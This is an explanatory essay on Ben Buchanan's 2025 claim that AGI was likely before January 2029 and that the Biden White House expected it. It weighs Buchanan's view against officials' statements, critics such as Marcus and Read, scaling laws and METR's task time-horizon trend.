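# Ben Buchanan's 2025 claim that the US government expected AGI within years

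## Ben Buchanan and the March 2025 interview

On 4 March 2025 *The New York Times* published an interview by its opinion columnist Ezra Klein with Ben Buchanan, who had been President Joe Biden's special adviser for artificial intelligence until that January. Buchanan said that AI able to do almost any mental task a person can do would probably arrive during the presidential term that had just begun. He also said that the Biden White House had expected this and had been building a foundation for the next administration to use.

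People in the field call such a system artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Klein released the conversation as *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, an episode of his New York Times podcast, and the first long rebuttal appeared the next day. Heads of AI companies had been making similar forecasts for some time. Buchanan had just left the White House, and people disagreed about how much that added to the forecast's credibility.

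### From hacking to AI policy

Buchanan trained as a scholar of cyber operations, in which states break into one another's computer networks to spy or do damage. He has a doctorate in war studies from King's College London and published *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) and *The Hacker and the State* (2020) before he entered government. He also ran the CyberAI Project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to his CSET page, *Ben Buchanan*.

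Buchanan's interest in AI goes back to about 2015. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a podcast recorded in late 2025, he told the host, Jordan Schneider, that cyber operations had come to seem like a game of cat and mouse, while AI raised questions about intelligence itself and seemed likely to matter far more widely. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recalled meeting Buchanan at Harvard in about 2016, when Buchanan was writing a paper called "Machine Learning for Policymakers". Allen was introducing him at a December 2024 event, transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024).

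Buchanan says his interest became a conviction between 2018 and 2020. Researchers were then working out the scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as its developers increase its size, training data and computing power. He took GPT-3, a text generator that the company OpenAI released in 2020, as further evidence that spending more made models more capable. He therefore held his view of where AI was going before he joined the government, and two years before ChatGPT made the subject popular. However, OpenAI's researchers had produced both GPT-3 and the scaling-laws paper he cites.

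Buchanan went to the White House in 2021. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had taken a senior post there and hired him under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets the government borrow specialists from universities. Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed it each month, according to official records reported in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The newspaper drew attention to CSET's dependence on Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donor had invested in the AI company Anthropic. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had answered only to Biden and the senior White House staff.

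In those first years he was part of a small group convinced that computing power would determine who led in AI. Most of their colleagues, he recalled, were occupied with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. The group pushed for the limits on chip exports to China that the administration introduced in October 2022. Buchanan told Schneider that in one meeting someone congratulated "Professor Buchanan" on working out the theory and pointed out that their work there was practical.

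Buchanan appears to have become special adviser in June 2023. Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025) gives that date. It also fits Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024), recorded in June 2024, in which Tammy Haddad asked him how things stood after a year in the job and he answered without correcting her. Berkman Klein Center's *A Conversation with Ben Buchanan on National Security and AI Policy*, the notice for a 2026 talk, has him in the post from 2021 to 2025, but those dates cover his whole White House service, part of which he spent as a director on the National Security Council.

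The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's staff list for 2 October 2023, OSTP (2023), gives Buchanan's title as assistant director for cybersecurity and artificial intelligence rather than special adviser. He may have formally held a position in that office while working as special adviser, or the list may have been out of date. By December 2024 he was working out of the chief of staff's office. After leaving government he became an assistant professor at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, the post listed in Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*.

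### Why Klein gave him a hearing

In the notes to the episode, Klein wrote that for a couple of months people had been calling him to say that AGI was close and the country wasn't ready. They included AI company employees, researchers who followed the companies' work, and people who had served in the White House. Buchanan was one of the callers. Klein wrote that he had been at the "nerve center" of AI policy for years and was "not connected to an A.I. lab". On air, Klein said more pointedly that Buchanan was "not being paid by the big A.I. labs" to say any of this, a remark Belshaw quotes in *Heaven is high, and the emperor is far away*.

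"Nerve center" is a largely accurate description. Buchanan coordinated the administration's work on AI, including the safety promises that leading companies made in July 2023, the executive order of October 2023 and a memorandum to the national security agencies in October 2024. Haddad asked him whether the president got an AI briefing along with his intelligence briefing, and Buchanan said that AI was often part of the intelligence briefing.

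His independence is harder to judge. Someone with no company paying him can still have learned much of what he knows from companies, and by the end of May 2025 Buchanan was advising Anthropic, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025), published by the news site Semafor. *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, a piece in the newsletter Understanding AI by a former colleague of Klein's, says Buchanan was trying to persuade journalists, policymakers and anyone else who would listen. This doesn't make his forecast wrong, but it does mean that listeners were hearing an advocate who had spent four years on policies that make most sense if AI is going to be very powerful.

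### The moment

At the time of the interview, Donald Trump had been back in office for six weeks. He had repealed Biden's executive order on AI, as his party's platform had promised. Among other things, the order required companies to give the government the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. At the CSIS event in December 2024, with 42 days left in the Biden administration, Buchanan had said that he understood the politics of the platform but foresaw "far more continuity" than change in the main lines of policy.

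The recent technical news was mixed, with evidence both for and against rapid progress. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones, and a price war followed. In February OpenAI had released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes a long report on what it finds. Klein told Buchanan that he had asked it for a report on how the constitutional system of James Madison's day copes with polarised national parties, and that in minutes it had produced something "at least the median" of what his own research teams would turn in after days. Then, less than a week before the interview appeared, OpenAI released GPT-4.5. The day after the interview appeared, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, published a rebuttal, *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*. He pointed out that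 GPT-4.5 had taken years of work and a great deal of money, was very expensive to use, and had met with "very mixed reviews". He took it to be the model that OpenAI had once meant to call GPT-5.

Klein's own view had changed since two years earlier, when, as Marcus recalled, he had found much of what language models wrote "surprisingly hollow". Other journalists were shifting in the same direction. In *Q&A* (2025), Camille Bromley of the *Columbia Journalism Review* counted Kevin Roose of the *Times*, the technology writer Casey Newton and Joshua Rothman of *The New Yorker* among those telling readers to take AGI seriously. In *The AI backlash backlash*, the journalist Max Read described what he saw as the third stage of a cycle. Enthusiasm had lasted through most of 2023, disappointment had followed, and now there was a backlash against the backlash. He granted that this was partly justified,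 since the models had become more reliable and more people had found real uses for them.

### Four terms

Most of the argument over the interview depends on the meaning of four terms. Buchanan defined AGI for Klein as "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do". This definition concerns only performance on cognitive tasks, so a machine could meet it without being conscious, working anything like a brain, or being able to do physical work such as laying bricks. Marcus disagreed with nearly everything Klein said about dates but thought the definition reasonable.

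Read objected that no test exists to show when a system has reached AGI, and that people use the word for everything from a machine god to software that handles office email. He gave the example of an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, first reported by The Information, which ties AGI to the ability to earn early investors about $100 billion in profits. The standard varied even within the one episode. Klein's notes refer to a system that can "beat" humans at almost any cognitive task, which is harder than doing the task, and then to "something like AGI", which may be easier. Buchanan also spoke of "transformative A.I.", a looser term for AI that changes the economy and society on a very large scale, whether or not it can do everything a person can. Buchanan's "almost any cognitive task" is still the clearest of these standards and the fair one for judging his forecast.

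A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of ability. People with "short timelines" expect it soon. Small differences between timelines matter here. Klein's callers said two to three years, which means 2027 or early 2028. Trump's term runs to January 2029. Understanding AI reported that Buchanan expected AGI before the end of the decade, which allows nearly two more years. Marcus gave AGI "almost zero chance" of arriving in two to three years, but a person could agree with him and still think AGI quite likely by 2030.

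An AI lab is a company that builds the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The word "lab" comes from research, and Buchanan's 2020 CSET paper, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, calls OpenAI "a leading AI research lab". But the labs also sell products and raise enormous sums from investors, so they stand to gain when people believe that AGI is near. This is why Klein pointed out that Buchanan did not work for one.

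Compute is the computing power needed to train a model or to run it. Buchanan's 2020 paper uses GPT-3 to explain it. OpenAI's engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. High-performance computers then worked through the text for days, adjusting some 175 billion numbers inside the model until it was good at predicting the next word. This took quadrillions of calculations. In his Foreign Affairs essay that year, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, Buchanan complained that policymakers focused on data and algorithms and treated compute as a boring commodity, even though it gave one country leverage over another. Compute depends on advanced chips, which a government can count and stop at a border, whereas an algorithm can leak in an email.

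### Two lines of criticism

Some critics thought Buchanan and his colleagues had been too ready to believe that AGI was near. Marcus was the most direct, arguing that the AI industry needs people to think AGI is imminent to justify its share prices, and that it has fooled a lot of officials who lack the technical training to know better. He was easier on Buchanan than on Klein, whom he accused of taking the forecast as given and leaving out nearly all the evidence against it. Read objected to the sources, writing that people inside the industry had been whispering for years that AGI was close, and that even the cleverest of them had little credibility left about when it would arrive.

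Other critics took Buchanan at his word and asked what the government had done about it. During the interview, in a passage excerpted in the LessWrong forum post *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, Klein told him that he found the policy conversation frustrating: it starts with the claim that perhaps the most transformative technology in human history will arrive in two or three years, and then somebody has to say what to do. A commenter on the post argued that officials who really understood what the labs said they were building would have moved at once to nationalise or ban it, so the government plainly "hasn't a clue". The commenter also doubted that the labs were right. *The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that talk of a race to AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already affects people's lives,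 and that the United States had backed the companies under both Biden and Trump.

The two complaints are hard to reconcile, since officials who had accepted the industry's story uncritically should have done something drastic. Klein had pressed Buchanan hard on why nobody in the administration seemed to have planned for the social disruption. A reader commenting under Read's essay thought the obvious answer was that neither Buchanan nor his colleagues really believed world-changing AI was coming.

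## What Buchanan claimed, and how far the White House shared it

The headline *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* combines a forecast that very capable AI will probably arrive before January 2029, a report that people in the Biden White House expected it, and a claim that "the government" knows it is coming. These need different kinds of evidence. Biden's staff could have expected AGI and been wrong, and AGI could arrive before 2029 even if Buchanan was the only person in the White House who expected it. Officials left speeches, interviews and a long presidential memorandum that help to show what they believed.

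### Klein's forecast and Buchanan's

Klein stated the forecast more strongly than Buchanan did. He said that people from the labs and from government kept telling him "It's really about to happen", a line that CJR quoted. In his notes for The New York Times, he wrote that AGI "is arriving in just a couple of years", presenting this as the general message from the people who contacted him. He added the hedge "or something like AGI" only later, when describing what Buchanan himself believed was on the horizon. Klein seems to have noticed that Buchanan's claim was slightly weaker than the headline.

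Commentators interpreted Buchanan's prediction differently. According to Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We're Not Ready)*, he thought AGI might be only a few years off and would likely arrive in Trump's second term. According to Understanding AI, he expected it by the end of the decade. Marcus attributed a weaker claim to him. When the business school professor Ethan Mollick suggested that leaders weren't treating AGI as "a real possibility in the near future", Marcus replied that Buchanan had basically endorsed that possibility throughout the interview.

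Seeing AGI as a real possibility is different from expecting it. A government that sees a one-in-ten chance of AGI within four years has good reason to prepare, just as homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

Buchanan and Klein roughly agreed on dates. When Klein said their conversation started from the premise that the technology would arrive in two to three years, Buchanan didn't correct him. He replied that someone could "draw the lines on the graph" and conclude that it was coming pretty soon, without yet having a plan for 2027 or 2028. They differed more over what would arrive and how certain it was. A fair reading of Buchanan's forecast is that AGI by his own definition, or something close to it, will probably exist by 20 January 2029.

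### A test for AGI

Read complained that no test for AGI exists. He thought nobody could devise one, because he saw intelligence as a social and cultural idea whose meaning shifts over time, rather than a threshold a machine can cross. He quoted Buchanan's definition and added only an "OK" emoji.

Read also disliked how the term AGI affects people's sense of time. He thought AI was already changing business and politics gradually, while talk of AGI reduces that process to a single moment that changes everything. Until then, people can only prepare and wait, as though for "a kind of eschatological product announcement". He told CJR that people picture Dr. Frankenstein throwing the switch, but that there won't be a morning when everyone wakes up and agrees that AGI is here. He preferred to compare language models with the printing press, an idea he took from an article by Henry Farrell and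 coauthors. He thought journalists could drop the term and still call the technology powerful.

Read is right about the switch, but a forecast with a deadline doesn't need one. A teacher can find out whether a child is fluent in French by the time she leaves school, even if nobody can name the day she became fluent. Read's point about intelligence also doesn't apply to Buchanan's definition, which is about tasks and doesn't include the word "intelligence". People routinely judge how well somebody has done a task when they mark an exam, pay a contractor or send back a draft.

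The vague parts of the definition are "a human" and "almost any". An average adult can't do tax law, so a machine that couldn't do it either would still match one. The sensible comparison is with somebody who does the task for a living. To test "almost any", researchers with no stake in the AI companies could list several hundred kinds of work that people do with a computer or a phone, including the long and tedious kinds. Professionals would then compare an AI system's results with those of their colleagues, without knowing which were which. Buchanan would have been right if by January 2029 the best system did at least as well on nine in ten of these, and wrong if it did so on half. The cut-offs are arbitrary, but the people arguing about his forecast disagreed by much more than the difference between them.

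Some failures would count heavily against Buchanan's claim even if AI systems performed well on average. After six months in a job, a person can know how the place works, keep a project on course when the instructions are vague, and notice that the client has asked for the wrong thing. If AI systems still couldn't do this in 2029, they would be unable to do a large part of ordinary mental work, and "almost any" would be false.

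Other evidence that people are sure to cite would do little to settle whether Buchanan was right. Proving a famous theorem would show skill at one hard task, and pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for half a century without being AGI. Large profits would show only that people want a product. Low unemployment wouldn't count against Buchanan, because he defined AGI by what a system can do, and employers may take years to use it.

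Read's objection is strongest against the phrase "something like AGI", because a forecaster who can fall back on that wording is hard to prove wrong. One person might use the phrase for a system that handled two-thirds of office work, and another for one that handled a third.

Buchanan seems to have been wary of the term AGI while he was in office. When Gregory Allen brought it up at the CSIS event in December 2024, Buchanan talked about general-purpose systems "without getting into the AGI discussion". He said these would have tremendous value for national security "even if they're not general intelligence". He also gave no date for AGI in a March 2024 interview with The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, which dealt mostly with hiring, chips, China and election disinformation. Officials have reasons to be careful in public, so he may well have had a private forecast. But since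 he didn't give one on either occasion, evidence of what the White House expected has to come from other sources.

### The group around Buchanan

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he arrived at the White House in 2021 with hypotheses that he believed were sound but "couldn't prove to anyone". He named Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins as members of the small group that shared his conviction about computing power, though the list may not be complete.

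Someone could hold that conviction and still think that AGI was thirty years away, or that the idea was silly. Buchanan went from it to expecting AGI within years because of the scaling laws. His colleagues may have done the same, but he has been careful not to claim that they did.

At CSIS, Allen asked Buchanan whether frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, had been on his mind when the administration introduced the chip controls in October 2022. Allen pointed out that officials may have reasons for a regulation beyond those the law requires them to give. Buchanan said that he himself had long believed in frontier AI, but he wouldn't say what anyone else had been thinking "because I did not have this conversation with other folks". He may have meant only that he hadn't checked with them before the event. Still, one would expect a different answer if his colleagues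 had spent 2022 discussing the approach of AGI.

The controls aren't evidence that the White House shared Buchanan's view, because an official could support them for reasons unrelated to AGI. Buchanan told The Cipher Brief that their purpose was to stop China from using AI to modernise its military and oppress its people, and he has since said that they make sense without any assumption about AGI.

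Buchanan gives much of the credit for the group's success to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. Sullivan "gave us a lot of rope", he told ChinaTalk. Buchanan said his own view on the chip controls was "always maximalist", while Sullivan had to balance concerns that "a dork like me" could ignore. In later years, Buchanan said, he and his colleagues had "top cover at every turn" from Sullivan, deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed and ultimately the president. This is good evidence that senior officials trusted the AI staff. But they could have done so without sharing the staff's predictions, and Sullivan's own words are a better guide to what he thought.

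### What senior officials expected

The most authoritative statement of the administration's view is the memorandum on AI and national security that Biden signed on 24 October 2024. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* called it by far the most comprehensive one yet, at nearly 40 pages. Officials worked on it for about a year, and in March Buchanan promised an interviewer that it would be ready by the end of July. Biden addressed it to more than 20 officials, from the vice president to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and a text that concerns so many offices usually ends up as something they can all accept.

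The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a "paradigm shift within the AI field" towards general-purpose systems that need enormous computing power. It says that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, but that the forces behind recent progress "show little sign of abating". It lists these forces as better algorithms, more efficient hardware, industry's growing willingness to invest, and larger sets of training data. It concludes that AI of this kind "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". The opening policy section, which contains this reasoning, gives no date for any level of ability and does not mention AGI.

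Buchanan worked on the memorandum and was confident about the trend, yet the sentence the president signed says only "may", which is weak wording for people who expect AGI within four years. Presidential documents tend to be cautious, and other passages suggest that the drafters were thinking well beyond chatbots. They wanted the government's AI Safety Institute to test whether models could carry out malicious behaviour on their own and whether they could automate the development of other dangerous models. The drafters would not have asked for these tests if they thought the technology had peaked, but such precautions can make sense even when the danger is fairly unlikely.

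The memorandum also has a classified annex, which seems unlikely to contain an AGI forecast. A senior official told reporters the day before the release that the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats", according to the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI for U.S. National Security* (2024). The same official said the administration's whole approach rested on the premise that frontier AI was "poised to shape geopolitical, military, and intelligence competition". At CSIS, Buchanan put the technology on a par with nuclear weapons and space flight. These are strong claims about how much AI would matter, but they don't specify how soon it would be able to do almost everything a person can.

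On the day of the release, Sullivan told an audience at the National Defense University that he had spent four years asking experts what to expect next and that they disagreed (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024). Some thought AI would keep growing exponentially and could bring one of the greatest technological shifts in history "well within this decade". Others thought progress had reached a plateau or soon would, and that the hard work of applying existing systems would matter most. Sullivan endorsed neither view. He called the degree of uncertainty "unprecedented" and said the government had to be ready for the full range of possibilities in 2025, 2027, 2030 and beyond.

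Sullivan's position differed from Buchanan's. He had listened to people who shared Buchanan's view and to people who thought it was wrong, and had decided that the country needed a policy that would work whichever side was right. The closest he came to a forecast was endorsing Biden's saying that the next ten years would bring more technological change than the last fifty, which many people could accept without expecting AGI.

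By January he sounded more alarmed. On the 13th, a week before he left office, a reporter asked him to name the greatest national security threat facing the next administration. Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025) reports that he said China and Russia would be easy answers, but chose the "scale, pace, and breathtaking speed" with which AI would transform the world. With three days left in the job, he phoned two journalists to warn that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America came out ahead, according to their account of the call, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

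Much of the most dramatic language in that article is the journalists' own. They wrote that the AI race made the Manhattan Project seem tiny, and "potentially God-like powers" is their paraphrase. Sullivan is quoted directly as warning that failure could put extremely powerful weapons in many hands, disrupt jobs and spread misinformation. He also said "I personally am not an AI doomer", and he gave no date for AGI. Axios added that in private Biden's senior officials always came back to China and weighed every move by whether it would keep China from getting ahead. If so, they could care intensely about AI and work on it every day without having to decide when AGI would come.

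Sullivan addressed the question directly in August 2025, on the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. The host, Nathan Labenz, asked how "AGI pilled" he was, meaning how far he had come to believe that very powerful AI is near. Sullivan replied that transformative AI within a couple of years was a "distinct possibility" and that governments had to make policy on that basis. He said he had taken the possibility very seriously in office, and that demonstrations of language models had impressed him early on. But he didn't think it was inevitable, or certain to come by 2027, 2028 or even 2030. He had a hard time with abstractions such as AI that keeps improving itself until a data centre contains a nation of geniuses. Labenz, who admired him, noted that AI had been a fairly small part of Sullivan's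 work for most of his four years in office.

After Klein's interview, former officials had some reason to remember taking AGI seriously. But Sullivan's answer is fairly trustworthy because it matches what he said in an October 2024 speech, when he had less to gain from saying it.

Buchanan thought AGI was likely and Sullivan thought it was possible, but both could honestly say that the White House had been preparing for it. Buchanan's report probably overstates only how certain AGI was. He told Klein that the administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming", while Sullivan would more likely have said that it might be coming.

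Other people in the White House had different concerns about AI. Before Buchanan spoke at CSIS, a panellist had remarked that the memorandum seemed to come from a different administration than the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding white paper from 2022, and the executive order of 2023. Buchanan borrowed a line from Walt Whitman, "We contain multitudes", and insisted that the same people had written all three. He then credited the blueprint to Alondra Nelson and her team at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, whom he didn't name on either occasion as believers in computing power.

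### The agencies

There is little evidence that officials below the White House expected AGI within years. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that some leaders of the intelligence agencies "got this", meaning the need to change their agencies as much as spy satellites had changed them in the early Cold War. He named David Cohen at the CIA and Avril Haines and Charles Luftig at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. He also praised Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, who he said had since lost his job. But these officials could see the need for change without having any date for AGI in mind.

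Elsewhere, officials often thought they were already dealing with AI. Buchanan said that when he raised the subject with people at the Pentagon, they often answered that they had been doing AI for a long time and had funded the research decades ago. They were right, but they were thinking of older, narrower systems. Buchanan has never worked at the Pentagon or in an intelligence agency, and he admitted to ChinaTalk that he couldn't be very confident about how much those institutions could change.

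Sullivan, who had dealt with all of them, told The Cognitive Revolution much the same. He said that brilliant people at the Pentagon saw both the promise and the danger of AI, but that there were cultural and bureaucratic obstacles to using it ("Hell yeah, there are"). He thought most members of Congress lacked a sense of urgency too.

The White House memorandum also suggests that agencies did not already expect AGI by 2029. It says the government "must urgently consider" how the new kind of AI could transform its national security work. Agencies wouldn't have needed a presidential order to start considering this if they had already expected AGI by then.

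### Whether a government can know such a thing

Readers discussing the interview on an online forum objected to the headline on similar grounds. One wrote that the government is too large and diffuse to simply say that it knows, or doesn't know, something this complicated. This reader thought that some individuals, teams and perhaps whole agencies understand AI, while others wouldn't know where to begin. Another disagreed, saying that a government knows about a thing once it turns its gaze on it, like the Eye of Sauron in *The Lord of the Rings*. The first reader replied that Sauron had turned his gaze on the Fellowship and still didn't realise that they meant to destroy the ring.

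By the end of 2024 AI had the government's attention, but officials did not have a shared forecast. That September the chief of staff, the national security adviser and the director of the National Economic Council had together called in the heads of AI companies, chip makers and utilities to discuss electricity for data centres. The closest thing to a forecast accepted across the government was the October memorandum, which explicitly ruled out certainty about AI's future.

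Buchanan's remarks in office suggest that the government had little secret information, although the word "knows" also hints at some. He told The Cipher Brief that, for the first time in probably a hundred years, the US government wasn't the one inventing a revolutionary technology, and that he valued talking to company executives and engineers because they understood how fast it was moving. By December 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share models with the AI Safety Institute before release. Buchanan told the CSIS audience that these included an OpenAI system that had come out the previous Friday. Early access to a finished model helps officials find its dangers, but it tells them little about what AI will be able to do in 2028.

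The present tense was also out of date, because the administration Buchanan was describing had left office six weeks before the interview. When he spoke to ChinaTalk late that year, he said he didn't know how far the intelligence agencies had got since. The new administration also had believers. Marcus named Elon Musk, whom he considered arguably Trump's top AI expert, and guessed that David Sacks, Trump's official AI adviser, was another.

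## Whether the trends in AI supported the forecast

When Buchanan told Klein that a person could "draw the lines on the graph", he was summarizing an argument he had believed since 2020. The argument was that AI models become more capable at a fairly predictable rate as developers use more computing power on them. Developers would keep using more, so anyone could extend the line and see that AI would soon do most of what people do with their minds.

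Marcus took the remark as an admission that nobody can be sure when AGI will come, and praised Buchanan for it. Klein emailed him to suggest that Buchanan had been more unsure about what to do than about the date. Klein was probably right, given the rest of Buchanan's sentence. By late 2025 Buchanan was, if anything, more confident. He told ChinaTalk that the scaling laws had held for five years and that he saw no signs of progress slowing.

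### What the scaling laws measure

Buchanan thinks the strongest technical signal was *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a paper that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI released in January 2020. The researchers trained language models of many sizes on web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. They measured how well each model predicted text that was not in its training data.

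They scored each model by its loss. At every point in a text, a model gives each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. The higher those probabilities, the smaller the loss.

When there is plenty of data, and developers choose the best size of model for their budget, the loss L depends on the computing power C that they spend on training:

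L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

The constant C₀ depends on details such as how the researchers split text into tokens. The exponent, 0.05, determines how quickly the loss falls as computing power increases. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a drop of about 11%.

Suppose a model typically gives the right token a one-in-20 chance, which is a loss of 3.0. With ten times the computing power, the loss would be 2.67 and the chance about one in 14. Another tenfold increase would raise the chance to about one in 11. Halving the original loss would take about a million times the original computing power.

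The returns are small but regular. Kaplan and colleagues found the same pattern across eight powers of ten in computing power. The model's design hardly mattered by comparison, and changing the ratio of its width to its depth forty-fold only slightly affected the loss. If scale mattered much more than design, Buchanan's emphasis on computing power made sense. GPT-3, released four months after the paper, had over a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in the study.

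The gains predicted by the formula shrink unless developers increase data along with model size, using roughly five times the data for a model eight times as big. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening, but they noted that it must eventually, because no model can reduce the loss to zero. According to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024), later researchers got a better fit by adding to the formula a constant that they interpret as the unpredictability of language itself. More computing power reduces only the part of the loss above this constant.

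No one knows quite why the scaling law holds. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls this a "fundamental question" that remains unclear. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the law as a local description of the data, because the slope can change from one set of conditions to another. Forecasters can still use a pattern that nobody has explained, but without an explanation they can't easily predict where it will stop working.

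### From predicting text to doing a job

Scaling trends give Buchanan's forecast limited support because they track how well a model predicts the next token, which is not a measure of how well it could do a job. When Kaplan and colleagues write that "performance" improves smoothly, they mean the loss, which measures the model's prediction error. Neither their graphs nor their formula shows how low the loss must be for a model to do an accountant's job.

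The loss is an average over every token, but in ordinary work some tokens matter far more than others. If a travel agent's email confirms a flight on the 12th when the customer asked for the 21st, the mistake ruins the holiday even though nearly every word in the email is right. A model could also lower its loss a good deal by getting better at punctuation and common phrases without getting any better at booking flights.

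Buchanan's defenders can reply that predicting text is harder than it seems. Reliably predicting the last line of a worked physics problem, for example, requires getting the physics right. As developers built bigger models, the models gained abilities that nobody had programmed into them, such as writing code and passing exams. Kaplan and colleagues also found that when a model got better at predicting text like its training data, it improved by a similar amount on books and Wikipedia. So there was good evidence that lowering a model's loss tends to make it more capable, but no formula for how much.

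When Buchanan spoke, there was still a wide gap between how well AI models did on tests and how well they did practical work. METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do on their own, described this gap two weeks after the interview in a post titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The best models were vastly better than people at predicting text and beat experts on most exam-style problems, but they couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as being a remote executive assistant. Predicting text better than a human was therefore not enough for AGI.

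### The supply of computing power

Buchanan's forecast also depended on computing power continuing to grow. In early 2025, AI companies were trying to expand it. Marcus put Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 15 times the size of Grok 2. But shortages were appearing. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reported that when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "out of GPUs", the chips that run such models. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that China was "crushing" the United States on the production of energy, which data centres need in enormous quantities.

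Two more tenfold increases in training compute before January 2029 would have required extraordinary construction and financing. Under the 2020 formula, they would have cut the loss by about 21%. Developers also find ways to get more out of each calculation, so the loss could fall further than the formula implies. But nobody in March 2025 could have known whether a 21% or 30% reduction would be enough for AGI.

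### METR's trend line

METR's researchers wanted a measure more clearly connected to work, so they chose how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes their 170 tasks, mostly in programming and machine learning. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. One of the longest, making a tool for testing trading strategies run much faster, takes eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, then had each AI model try each task about eight times.

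The longer a task takes a person, the less likely a model is to complete it. METR fitted a curve to this decline and defined a model's time horizon as the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. Task length is the time a person needs, and the AI usually finishes faster. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. METR put Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at about one hour. Over those six years, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

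The study appeared on 19 March 2025, so it was not part of the evidence Buchanan offered Klein. But it includes the kind of graph he was talking about, with human working time plotted instead of loss. Trump's term ends 46 months after March 2025, which is enough time for about 6.6 doublings. Doubling one hour 6.6 times gives roughly 95 hours, more than two weeks of full-time work.

Kwa and colleagues chose a month of work, or 167 hours, as their milestone. They cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that a system able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for a task would also beat them at founding startups and making scientific discoveries. The researchers warn that a one-month horizon on software tasks isn't the same as Ngo's standard, though they think a system with that horizon might be quite general. Their central estimate for when AI would reach the one-month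 horizon was mid-2029, about six months after Buchanan's deadline.

How well this supports him depends on the speed of the trend. METR was fairly confident only that the horizon doubles between one and four times a year. One doubling a year would give a horizon of about 14 hours by January 2029, which is less than two days' work. Four a year would give about 41,000 hours, or twenty years' work. Fitting the line to 2024's models alone gives a doubling time of 143 days and a horizon of around 900 hours, but Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the recent trend because it was based on so few models.

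METR pointed out that, because growth is so rapid, even a tenfold error in measuring the horizon would move its forecast dates by only about two years. An error of that size would matter little to a forecast of whether AI will transform the economy this century, but it could determine whether Buchanan was right.

The 95-hour figure also assumes that succeeding half the time is good enough. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons were four to six times shorter at 80% reliability, so the same trend would reach only 16 to 24 hours by the deadline. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that if models can do a task half the time now, their successors will do it 80% of the time in about 14 months, after two more doublings. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalyses METR's data, shows the whole curve of success rates instead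 of only the 50% point.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so extending the trend to 95 hours goes far beyond most of what the researchers had tested. The tasks also came with clear instructions and had results that a computer could mark. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness", counting features such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on the messier ones. They found no sign that progress on those tasks was levelling off, which is an important point in Buchanan's favour, but even the messier tasks were less messy than much office work.

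The people METR timed were also new to each project, and people who know a project work much faster. On problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held for longer work, a task that took a newcomer 95 hours would take someone who knew the project about five to 19 hours.

The most important limitation is that the trend line measures software tasks, while the forecast was about "almost any cognitive task". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it keeps up to date, reports similar growth in other fields but from different starting points. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in some kind of work were a hundred times shorter than in programming, the same trend would have brought it to just under an hour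 by January 2029.

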